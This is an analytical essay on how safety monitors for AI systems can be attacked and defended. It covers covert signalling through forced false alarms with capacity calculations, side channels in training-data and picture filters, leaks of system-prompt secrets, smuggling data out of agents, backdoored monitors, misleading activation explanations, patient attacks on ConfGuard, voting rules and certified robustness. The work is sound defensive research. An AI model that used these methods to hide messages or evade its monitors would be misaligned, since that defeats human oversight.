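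Other observers never interact with the monitor directly. If a service sends flagged requests to a different model, the customer may notice a change in style or speed. On a public website, anyone can check whether a post has disappeared or taken unusually long to appear, so the receiver needs no account and no contact with the sender.

### How much an alarm can carry

The sender only needs to force false alarms, not missed detections. An unaltered harmless picture passes the monitor and stands for 0, and a harmless picture altered to trigger it stands for 1. Forbidden content would also raise an alarm, but harmless content is easier to explain afterwards.

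Let X be what the sender wants, 1 for an alarm and 0 for none, and let Y be what the receiver sees. The number of bits that each item carries is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H measures uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose the alarm goes off 97% of the time when the sender wants it and 1% of the time otherwise, and the sender wants it for half the items. The receiver then sees an alarm on 49% of items, so H(Y) is almost exactly 1 bit. Once the sender's choice is known, the remaining uncertainty about the alarm is the average of H(0.97) = 0.194 and H(0.01) = 0.081, or about 0.138 bits. Each item therefore carries about 0.86 bits, and sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 300 items.

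| Alarm when wanted | Alarm when not wanted | Bits per item | Items for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 0.86 | about 300 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.57 | about 450 |
| 80% | 14% | 0.34 | about 740 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 | about 920 |

Altered pictures set off guard models about 80% of the time, and two other guards have normal false alarm rates of 1% and 14% on ordinary text. The combinations are only illustrations, since the rates come from different guards. In the last row, one signal in five is wrong, and each signal carries only 0.28 bits because the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong.

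These totals assume an ideal error-correcting code, which real codes approach only on long messages. A crude code would send each bit three times and take the majority value. For the first row, that would require 768 items and deliver the whole key without error about 69% of the time.

An operator would probably notice an account that triggers an alarm on half its requests. A sender can use far fewer alarms by spreading them over more requests, because the receiver also learns from the requests that pass. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 requests out of 1,000, so five alarms among 1,000 requests can carry almost 43 bits if there are no errors. Six such batches could carry the key with 30 alarms in 6,000 requests, compared with about 150 alarms when the sender uses alarms and passes equally often.

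Monitors with more possible outputs can carry more information. If a sender can choose freely among four labels, each item carries 2 bits. When the organisers of ICML got reviewers' language models to repeat two phrases from a list of 170,000, each pair carried about 34 bits. A written report that an attacker fully dictates could contain the entire key.

### Filters that leak without a sender

Information can also leak without anyone trying to send it, through what security researchers call a side channel. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on several filters that surround AI models. In the attacks on filters that check queries and answers, the attacker only submitted queries and watched the results.

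One such filter prevents a language model from repeating its training data word for word. If the filter works perfectly, anything the model writes isn't in that data. To check whether a particular text is in the data, the attacker fills a prompt with repetitions of it, a pattern that almost any capable model would continue. If the model doesn't continue it, the filter probably blocked the text, so the text is probably in the training data.

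The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of freely available language models. They put 1,000 private keys of the kind people use to log in to other computers on the filter's list, but did not train the models on them, so the models had no keys to leak. The attacker began with the standard first line of a key, guessed the next fragment, tested the guess against the filter, and repeated this. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys. It took 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model, or about four days at one query a second.

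They also tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant with a similar filter, by asking it to reproduce changes that programmers had made to a public project over several years. With the filter on, it could reproduce every sampled change made after October 2021, which suggested that its training data ended around then.

These two filters only look for copying, but another experiment attacked a filter much closer to a safety monitor. It was meant to catch attackers who submit many slightly different versions of a picture while searching for one that fools a classifier. The filter stored fingerprints of all users' pictures and rejected any new picture that closely matched one. An attacker could therefore upload a picture and, if the filter rejected it, infer that someone had probably submitted it before. In a test with 1,000 pictures that simulated users had submitted and 1,000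 that they had not, the attack got every one right.

Two people could use this filter to communicate, although Debenedetti and colleagues did not try it. They would agree on a list of 256 unrelated pictures. The sender would upload the ones that stand for 1, and the receiver would later upload all 256 and note which ones the filter rejected. This works like Lampson's locked file. Each picture would work only once, because the receiver's upload also leaves a fingerprint.

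The operator could close this channel by keeping a separate history for each user. But an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading the altered pictures over many accounts, which is why the filter pooled everyone's queries. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as a strong tension between security and privacy.

### What a refusal gives away

Refusals can also reveal something about the content that caused them. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, set out to test 363 language models by giving each a random 16-character code and telling it never to reveal the code. They got 296 of the models to write it out. They also noticed that Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro was more likely to refuse when a text contained part of the code.

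Such a tendency could be very useful to an attacker. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of 16 letters and digits, far too many to try. If a refusal reliably confirmed each correct character in turn, an attacker would need at most 62 guesses per position, or 992 for the whole code. With only a tendency to refuse, the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times. Serpa and colleagues treat the behaviour as a single observation that needs its own study.

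A similar idea concerns flaws in software. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, proposes that defenders can treat an intervention by a model's safeguards as a sign of a problem worth investigating. This is plausible, because a model that explains most of a program but refuses to discuss one function may have detected a way to attack that function. An attacker could draw the same inference from the refusal.

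No academic study seems to have tested how well this works. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions have a flaw, and the model refuses to discuss half of the flawed functions and 5% of the others. It would refuse about 55 times, and only 5 of those refusals would involve a real flaw. Most refusals would be false alarms, but searching the refused functions first would still save time, because about 9% of them would have a flaw, compared with 1% of all functions.

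One difficulty, seen in *MobileCybench*, is that a refusal may depend on the kind of attack under discussion, or on which model is reading, as much as on the code. The provider blocked one of the two affected agents in 21 of 52 runs that involved attacking through a malicious app, but in only 3 of 44 that involved a remote attacker. It blocked the other agent at similar rates in both settings.

### Hiding, delaying and limiting verdicts

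*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter, made by Metere's company, for the messages an AI agent sends. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the agent and wants to smuggle data out, and it measures how much information gets past several defences.

In one test, the attacker hid bits in the time gaps between messages. Rounding the sending times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a constant rate reduced the measured capacity to zero. Metere made the constant rate optional because users would wait longer for the agent's messages.

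A monitor could likewise hide how long each check took by returning every verdict after the same delay. If most checks took 0.2 seconds and a few took 5, every honest user would have to wait 5 seconds. The delay would not hide the verdict itself.

With all its defences on, the filter reduced every text and timing channel in the tests to zero. Metere wrote the encoding programs for these tests, so an unfamiliar method might still get information through. Metere also notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. A monitor's alarm gives the agent a similar choice. Even if software rewrites every message so that the wording carries no hidden information, an observer can still see which messages the monitor blocked.

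Random verdicts make the alarms harder to read, but they also add many wrong verdicts. If an operator adds a false alarm to 20% of the items that the monitor would otherwise pass, the capacity in the first example falls from 0.86 to 0.52 bits, and sending the key takes about 490 items instead of 300. A fifth of honest requests also fail. Reversing 20% of all verdicts at random would lower the capacity to 0.25 bits, but it would also let through a fifth of the dangerous content that the monitor had caught.

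*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates what could leak from a large AI data centre. Under a hypothetical international agreement, inspectors check all the traffic while the operator tries to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. The figures are calculated rather than measured.

They propose a device that holds data packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it released a batch every 10 milliseconds, the operator could still send up to 19 bits per batch by varying the number of packets. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would take 14 batches, or about a seventh of a second. Fixing the number and order of the packets on each connection would remove most of this channel but would briefly delay honest traffic.

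A faked hardware failure is closer to a forced false alarm, because both look like ordinary faults. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 processors. If the operator faked that many and chose where each answer broke off, each failure could carry up to 13 bits, or roughly 1,000 bits a day in total. Sending the key would take 20 failures, or about five hours. Inspectors could look for suspicious failure rates, or the device could add fake failures of its own, though honest users would then lose some of their answers.

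The operator would have little reason to use failures if a faster route was open. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small variations in the text of AI answers could carry about 40 million bits per second in the worst case. Someone who can hide data in text doesn't need alarms either. Alarms become attractive once an operator has closed the larger channels, or when the sender wants every message to look innocent.

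Batching can work well when outsiders don't need individual verdicts. If a website publishes only the number of posts it blocked out of every 100, that number carries at most log₂ 101 bits, or about 6.7. Sending the key would then take at least 39 batches, or 3,900 posts. But the website would also have to hide which posts it had blocked, even from the people who wrote them, who would want to know.

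Hiding a verdict from the person it affects is more drastic. Apple's planned photo scanner would have hidden each match from the phone and its owner. A chatbot service could replace its fixed refusal message with varied, ordinary-looking replies and keep the real verdicts in a private log. Honest users then wouldn't know whether to rephrase a request, report a mistake or appeal.

Limiting the number of verdicts gives the strongest guarantee, because n yes-or-no verdicts can carry at most n bits. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the 0.86-bit channel would need three days to deliver the key, and an operator who changed keys daily would make the stolen key useless before it fully arrived. Metere sets a similar budget for each destination. The filter estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the budget runs out. The estimates are deliberately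 high, so harmless attachments can use up the budget too.

A limit on requests restricts the busiest honest users most, and a sender can get around it by using many accounts. Limiting what each receiver can see would work even against a sender with many accounts, but this is impossible where anyone can watch posts disappear from a public page.

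## Checking a report against evidence the attacker cannot move

Hiding or limiting verdicts reduces what an attacker gains from a false alarm but doesn't correct it. An operator can also check each report against separate evidence and hold back any that doesn't fit. The Provenance Gate did this with a trusted record of each case, which malware scanners and AI reviewers usually lack. Two experiments from 2026 tested possible substitutes for that record, one based on the physics of an engine and the other on the internal activity of a language model.

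### Limits on how fast an engine can wear

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. A neural network uses recent sensor data to estimate how many more cycles the engine will run before it fails. The agent then orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or nothing. An attacker who slightly alters the sensor readings can force a false alarm by lowering the estimate for a healthy engine, or suppress a warning by raising it for a failing one.

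The obvious check is to accept any estimate within a possible range, here 0 to 125 cycles. It catches little, because an estimate of 3 cycles is perfectly possible for some engine, though not for one that had 90 cycles left yesterday. ConfGuard therefore compares each estimate with the same engine's history, using two facts about wear. Remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. (The estimate stops at 125, so a new engine stays at that value for a while.)

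Let f be the new estimate, fᵢ one of the last 30 estimates that the monitor accepted, and jᵢ its age in cycles. Each old estimate implies that the engine now has about fᵢ − jᵢ cycles left. If A is the median of these values, the monitor refers the case to a person when

f < A − τ or f > A + τ,

where τ is a tolerance for ordinary errors. For estimates near the cap, the upper limit uses fᵢ without subtracting its age. Suppose the history implies 80 cycles and τ is 20. The monitor accepts an estimate of 62 but refers one of 15, which has fallen too fast, or 105, which has risen. A rejected estimate does not enter the history, so a failed attack cannot shift the limits.

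Arunkumar and colleagues chose the tolerance by running the monitor on unattacked engines, aiming to refer at most 5% of readings on average. In the test, the monitor referred 2.7%.

### The test on 100 engines

The simulated engines come from NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* and have one operating condition and one kind of fault. Each attack began when an engine started to wear and continued from then on. A fixed rule, rather than the language model, turned each estimate into a maintenance decision. The table gives the share of readings from healthy engines that led to a false order for immediate maintenance.

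| Attack | Fixed range of 0 to 125 | Limits from the engine's history |
|---|---|---|
| The same small change to every reading | 100% | 14.2% |
| The most damaging change, ignoring the monitor | 100% | 13.8% |
| A patient attack that keeps each step within the limits | 100% | 63.8% |

In the first two attacks, ConfGuard alerted a person before the first false order on every engine. It never did so against the patient attacker, who exploits the way the monitor updates its history. If the history implies 100 cycles and the tolerance is 20, the attacker starts with estimates of about 81. The monitor accepts them, and once they make up most of the history, the expected value falls to about 81 and the monitor will accept 62. A longer history slows this down. When the history held only the last five estimates, the patient attacker succeeded 86.8% of the time.

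The 63.8% is an upper bound, because the simulated attacker could set the estimate to any reachable value and replan at every reading. Real attackers would have less precise control.

Engineers knew about patient attackers long before AI agents scheduled maintenance. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who always avoids detection and measured how much damage that attacker could do. They found that tests which add up small deviations limit the damage better than tests which judge each reading alone. One such test keeps a running total,

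Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ),

where rₖ is the gap between the expected and reported values, and δ is an allowance for normal error. If the gap is 19 at every reading, a test with a limit of 20 never raises an alarm. With δ = 5, the total grows by 14 each time and passes 60 at the fifth reading. In a water treatment plant that the researchers used for experiments, only the running total caught an attack that kept a pump on while reporting it as off.

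A running total would not help ConfGuard much if the expected value kept adjusting to the attacker. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating a long run of steps in one direction as a warning, but they give no results for that test alone.

The limits still have an advantage over a detector that looks for unusual sensor data. One such detector stopped the fixed change completely. But when attackers knew its threshold and had a single attempt, they forced false alarms on 50.4% of healthy readings, against 4.6% for ConfGuard. The detector's score has no physical meaning, so staying below its threshold does not limit how far the estimate can move. ConfGuard also did well on data from an air compressor unit on the Porto metro, where a single attempt succeeded on 10.4% of healthy readings, against 99.8% with a fixed range. However, those data contain only two failures.

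### Forcing an alarm and suppressing one

The patient attacker suppressed warnings about failing engines 22.1% of the time, whichever monitor was in use and even with none. The neural network limited the attacker's success, because the allowed changes to the sensor data could lower its estimate by a median of 67.0 cycles but raise it by a median of only 8.8.

Arunkumar and colleagues do not explain why this network's estimates are so much easier to push towards failure. The cap may be part of the reason, since a healthy engine's estimate has little room to rise when it is already near 125. Another network might be easier to push upwards, so an operator cannot expect ConfGuard to keep the suppression rate this low. In a separate calculation, a one-time attacker could move the estimate by up to 65 cycles in either direction. ConfGuard's limits reduced suppressed warnings in that case from 15.1%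 to zero, so they can stop sudden increases in the estimate.

Suppression is rarer but much more expensive. The study prices a missed failure at $50,000, 250 times the $200 price of unnecessary maintenance.

An attacker can also target ConfGuard's own alarm instead of the maintenance decision. The researchers made ConfGuard refer 96.1% of cases to a person by pushing estimates outside the limits. This attack, called alarm flooding, costs about $43 per decision at $45 per referral. The flood is easy to notice because ConfGuard normally refers few cases. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend capping referrals but did not test a cap, and a cap would not settle how to handle cases beyond it.

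### Explanations that are false but score well

While a language model reads or writes, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe these numbers in English and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild them from the description. Anthropic uses the descriptions to audit its models before release, for example to find signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so.

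The reconstruction score measures how well the rebuilt numbers ĥ match the originals h. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, defines it as

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and c₀ is its average for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

This check can miss false details in a description, even though the numbers existed before anyone described them, because the reconstructor can ignore those details and rebuild the numbers from the rest of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that nothing in the training goal requires the text's meaning to relate to the numbers.

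Dingeto measured the problem by changing one claim at a time in descriptions of the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B, a freely available model, and recalculating the score. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the score. That share is probably too low, because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, the score seems to depend mainly on the general topic, since paraphrasing a description left a score of 0.75, while hiding its content words reduced the score to 0.04.

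Many of the details are also wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of these tools that Anthropic released. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims in their descriptions. The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, another model could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and confirm them by other methods.

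In small models trained on invented stories, Dingeto found that the describing model and the reconstructor, which had learned together, used false words as a private code. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her in a market with a mirror but scored 0.94, and changing either false word lowered the score. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor that Dingeto trained separately mostly ignored the coded words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their own, much larger models.

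### A probe that reads the activity directly

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under examination. During its training, small added predictors try to recover chosen facts from its internal numbers, and the training rewards the model for making this easy. If L is the usual error in predicting text, P the predictors' error and w a weight, the model learns to minimise

L + wP.

Afterwards, an auditor trains a new probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers as input rather than the description, so editing the description cannot change that input.

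Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a probe that predicted which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the text the model had just read. The attacker took an honest description and replaced a word that had occurred with one that had not. Choosing the false word at random lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173. Choosing the word that kept the score highest lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less.

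The table shows how often the probe would rank a true claim above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing.

| How the attacker chose the false word | Model trained with RECAP | Model without RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| To keep the reconstruction score high | 0.952 | 0.508 |
| To fool the probe | 0.909 | 0.242 |

The last row assumes that the attacker has a copy of the probe. Without RECAP, this attacker could easily find absent words that the probe classified as present, so the result is worse than guessing.

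The protection covered only the chosen words. On other words, the probe scored 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it, even against random lies. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which facts will matter, and "this word occurred" is much simpler to define than "this model is planning to deceive someone". The probe also checks only what the description states, so it can't flag a true word that an attacker has deleted. The auditor would have to look for missing facts separately.

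RECAP did not measurably worsen the model's text predictions. But its effect almost completely disappeared after 2,000 steps of ordinary further training, so a developer would have to keep using it. Applying it at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. Dingeto tested only one small pretrained model. A company that buys a finished model could not add RECAP without training the model further.

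### What counts as independent

A separate program is not enough if it relies on the same evidence. Another check in ConfGuard works out a decision from the estimate by a fixed rule and rejects the agent's decision if the two differ. This protects well against prompt injection in a maintenance manual, because the manual cannot alter the sensor data. In tests with the language model Qwen3-14B, planted instructions changed the decision 29% of the time without the check and never with it.

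When the attacker altered the sensor data, the same check on its own raised the share of harmful decisions from 54% to 88%. It made the agent follow the false estimate in cases where the agent would sometimes have ordered a cautious inspection. The share fell to 12% when the limits on wear were also in force. Sensor data is therefore useful as independent evidence only against an attacker who cannot alter it.

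The attacker must also remain unable to influence the evidence over time. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated ConfGuard's history only at inspections, every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the old reference no longer matched the engine's condition and the monitor had to allow a wider range. A fresh measurement that the attacker cannot influence would be better than either, but it would cost money.

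Evidence that an attacker cannot change may still not contain the answer. The probe on the model without RECAP used numbers that no edit to the description could change, but it did no better than guessing against the score-maximising attacker.

Claims about why a model did something need a different kind of evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an internal state correctly and still be wrong about what the state does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims about the source text by briefly rewarding true ones, but the improved tool was hardly better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer.

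Šekrst and Geld prefer to change the model's internal state and see what it does. They describe an earlier experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. Such experiments take a lot of work and are hardest to design for hidden motives, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

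A model's internal activity is independent evidence when an attacker can only edit a description of it. However, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can partly alter the activity that monitors read.

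## What the cases share, and which designs resist which degree of control

The table compares the main cases by the control that attackers gained and the access they needed.

| Case | Control reached | Access needed | What it bought or could buy | Where seen | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered phishing pages | Misses | Editing one's own page | Doubt about a dangerous page | Real attacks | Analysts checked uncertain cases |
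| Harmless code added to Android malware | Misses, up to 96.4% | Editing one's own app | Malware passed as harmless | Experiments | Monotone scores |
| Decoy packets, 2001 | Forced false alarms with a chosen accusation | Published rules | Buried alerts, crashed detectors | Public tools and tests | Connection checks |
| Poisoned spam filter, 2008 | Forced false alarms | Sending mail that the filter trains on | Lost mail, or one blocked bid | Experiments | Testing messages before training, which often failed to protect a single target |
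| NeuralHash, 2021 | Forced matches, which amount to framing | The hash and a listed code | A flagged account | Experiments only | Match threshold, second hash, human review |
| Altered templates and pictures, 2024–2026 | Forced false alarms, some with a chosen category | Usually the guard's parameters and a way into someone else's request | Other people's requests blocked | Experiments | Poor transfer of pictures to other guards |
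| Weapons requests in malware, 2026 | Refusals, which can become misses or false alarms | Editing one's own file | Malware that nobody examines | Real attacks, success unconfirmed | Further checks after a refusal |
| Text requesting a good verdict | Dictated reports | Editing one's own file or paper | A clean verdict or a high score | Real files and papers; successes measured in experiments | Differences between models and wordings |
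| Supplier's backdoor | Full control of a two-label monitor | Building the monitor | Either verdict on any input | Proofs and experiments | The strongest proof covers only simple networks |
| Reprogramming | Answers to the attacker's own question | Full access or many queries | Free computing | Experiments | The content changes too much to be useful |
| Alarms used as a code | Forced false alarms on the sender's own content | An account and a view of the verdicts | Hidden messages | Related leaks in experiments | Limits on the number of verdicts |
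| Altered engine sensors, 2026 | False alarms (63.8%), suppressed warnings (22.1%) | Control of the sensor data | Needless repairs or a missed failure | Simulation | Limits based on the engine's history |

In the confirmed real attacks, people edited their own phishing pages, malware or research papers. Forcing an alarm on someone else usually requires a way to alter that person's content, which may be why it appears mostly in experiments. But a forced false alarm also looks like an ordinary mistake, so someone whose photo of a van is rejected has little reason to suspect an attack. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

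Only the supplier of a monitor came close to full control. Outsiders could usually cause one kind of error or choose among a few labels. Monitors that write text were the exception, because some wrote the report the attacker asked for.

### Combining three monitors

One defence is to use several monitors. Suppose an attacker can make each of three monitors give the wrong verdict with probability p, whether the aim is a missed detection or a false alarm. Assume that the attacker's successes against different monitors are independent, and that the monitors judge unaltered content correctly.

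If an attacker controls each of three monitors independently with probability p, and any one monitor can raise the system's alarm, forcing a miss requires control of all three, which has probability p³. Forcing a false alarm requires control of at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)³. If the system raises an alarm only when all three monitors do, the two probabilities swap.

Under a two-out-of-three rule, the attacker needs control of exactly two monitors or all three. The probability is

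3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

for either kind of error.

| Rule | Misses at p = 0.2 | Forced false alarms at p = 0.2 | Misses at p = 0.8 | Forced false alarms at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarms | 0.8% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| All must alarm | 48.8% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Two of three must alarm | 10.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

A single monitor would fail 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. A majority vote of three monitors therefore fails less often than a single monitor when p is below one half, and more often when p is above it.

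The best rule also depends on how much harm each error does. At p = 0.2, switching from a majority vote to "any one alarms" prevents 9.6 misses per hundred attempts to cause a miss, but adds 38.4 false alarms per hundred attempts to cause one. If attackers try both equally often, the switch reduces total harm when a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. In the maintenance study, a missed engine failure cost 250 times as much as an unnecessary repair, well above that threshold. However, an attacker who knows the rule can try to force false alarms far more often and flood the staff with them.

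A monitor with an undetectable backdoor has p = 1 for whoever holds the key. If the other two monitors have p = 0.2, the key holder defeats the majority rule 36% of the time. If a single monitor is enough to raise the alarm, the key holder causes a miss only 4% of the time but can force a false alarm every time. Buying monitors from different suppliers can therefore limit the damage from one dishonest supplier, but not for both kinds of error at once.

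The system also needs a rule for missing verdicts. A refusal counts as a vote for "safe" if the system fails open and "unsafe" if it fails closed, so an attacker who can only cause refusals may still control some of the votes.

Voting works for fixed labels because the system can count them. If the monitors name different crimes, the system can hold the case without accepting any accusation. Voting does little to protect the text of written reports, because three reports can agree on the verdict and still contain different false details.

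### Why the monitors may fail together

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that monitors fail independently. They often share training data, an underlying language model or mistaken criteria for danger, so one attack may fool all of them.

Suppose half of all attacks have the same result on every monitor, while the other half have independent results. At p = 0.2, the chance of a miss under "any one alarms" becomes

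0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 10.4%.

That is 13 times the original 0.8%. The majority rule does less badly, rising from 10.4% to 15.2%.

In an extreme example, a vote over three of GPT-4o-mini's own answers lowered an attack's success rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 10.3%.

Different guards look much better in the transfer tests by Shi and colleagues, where attacks succeeded on another guard at most 3.7% of the time. If an attacker has an 80% chance of fooling the guard they know and a 3.7% chance of fooling each of two others, a majority vote of the three would reduce forced false alarms to about 6%, assuming the results are independent.

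But that calculation assumes the attacker ignores the other two guards. If the attacker could tune one picture against all three and still have an 80% chance of fooling each, the majority rule would fail 89.6% of the time. A single picture may not be able to do this, because a change that fools one guard could interfere with a change meant for another. Low transfer shows only that an attack developed on one guard seldom happens to work on others.

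Secrecy can keep an attacker in the easier position to defend against, as with Apple's undisclosed second hash.

### Proving that a small change cannot work

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a monitor's verdict on a particular input. Unlike a test, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates for large neural networks. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and uses the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this can withstand. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the result stays the same for any change smaller than

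R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1. With two labels, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 90% of noisy copies of a harmless picture would receive the label "safe". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64. An attacker could change one colour value by up to 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each, without causing a false alarm.

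The guarantee applies to whichever label is most common, so it covers misses as well as forced false alarms. It also protects wrong verdicts, such as when the monitor calls a harmless picture dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on photos from ImageNet. In the table, "certified accuracy" is the approximate share of photos that the classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

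| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These changes are small compared with those used in the attacks on guard models. Shi and colleagues allowed every colour value to change by up to 8 steps. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that permits a total change of about 12 on the scale that R uses, or 19 times the 0.64 in the example. More samples cannot close the gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the operator could certify a radius of only about 1.9 with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise would extend the radius but also hide more of the picture.

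An operator can shift the protection from one error to the other. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when it flags more than a share τ of the noisy copies, and q is the share it would flag for a particular picture. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result from which the certified radius follows:

R = σ |Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(τ)|.

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 50%, a dangerous picture with q = 90% and a harmless one with q = 10% both have a radius of 0.64. Lowering τ to 20% raises the dangerous picture's radius to 1.06, which makes a miss harder to force, but cuts the harmless picture's radius to 0.22, which makes a false alarm easier to force.

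### Newer certificates for pictures and text

Many systems do not use smoothing because it takes too much computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a tight guarantee typically requires between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network for each input. The network usually also needs training on noisy pictures, which can make it less accurate on clean ones.

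Their method runs the network once and estimates mathematically how noise would affect the result. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, with nearly a tenth of the computation. On two small devices, it was up to 494 times faster. The method saves computation by treating the network as approximately linear near each input, so the guarantee depends on how well that approximation holds.

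Text needs a different kind of noise because a number such as 0.2 can't be added to a word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) randomly deletes tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads, then classifies the shortened copies and uses the most common label. Its certificate covers a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the method only deletes tokens.

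This works because two similar texts often become identical once enough tokens are removed. The more often this happens, the less the two texts' results can differ. As with images, the guarantee applies to any label, so it covers both missed detections and forced alarms.

Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain understandable, so Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the text's length. In four language tasks, the median number of altered texts that a certificate covered was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. That increase could correspond to only four or five more edits, because a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about ten million possible single-token substitutions. An attacker who surrounds a harmful answer with paragraphs of harmless padding makes far more changes than that.

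### Erase-and-check protects in one direction

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) developed a certificate for longer additions. They wanted to stop attackers from getting forbidden requests past a filter by adding strange strings of tokens. Their method, erase-and-check, removes the possible additions and checks what remains.

In its simplest form, it assumes that the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end. The procedure has three steps:

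1. Check the whole request with an ordinary filter.
2. Remove the last token and check again, then remove the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Report the request as harmful if the filter flags any version.

Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags request P and 0 otherwise, and let E be the result of erase-and-check. If an attacker adds a string α of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. Therefore

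E(P + α) ≥ F(P).

If the filter catches the original request, erase-and-check must catch the altered one, so the certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests. Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% of 120 test requests with a smaller classifier that they trained for the task.

More general attacks require many more checks. If the addition can appear anywhere as a single block, the number of versions to check grows roughly as the request's length times d. If the added tokens can be scattered, it grows roughly as the request's length to the power d. Even with the faster classifier, checking for up to six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per request.

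The guarantee covers only missed detections. The two versions correctly classified about 97% and 98% of ordinary harmless requests when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, but Kumar and colleagues did not certify against an attacker making a harmless request look harmful. They wrote that "such an attack makes little sense in practice" because users would only get their own requests rejected. This reasoning leaves out an attacker who can alter a template that someone else uses.

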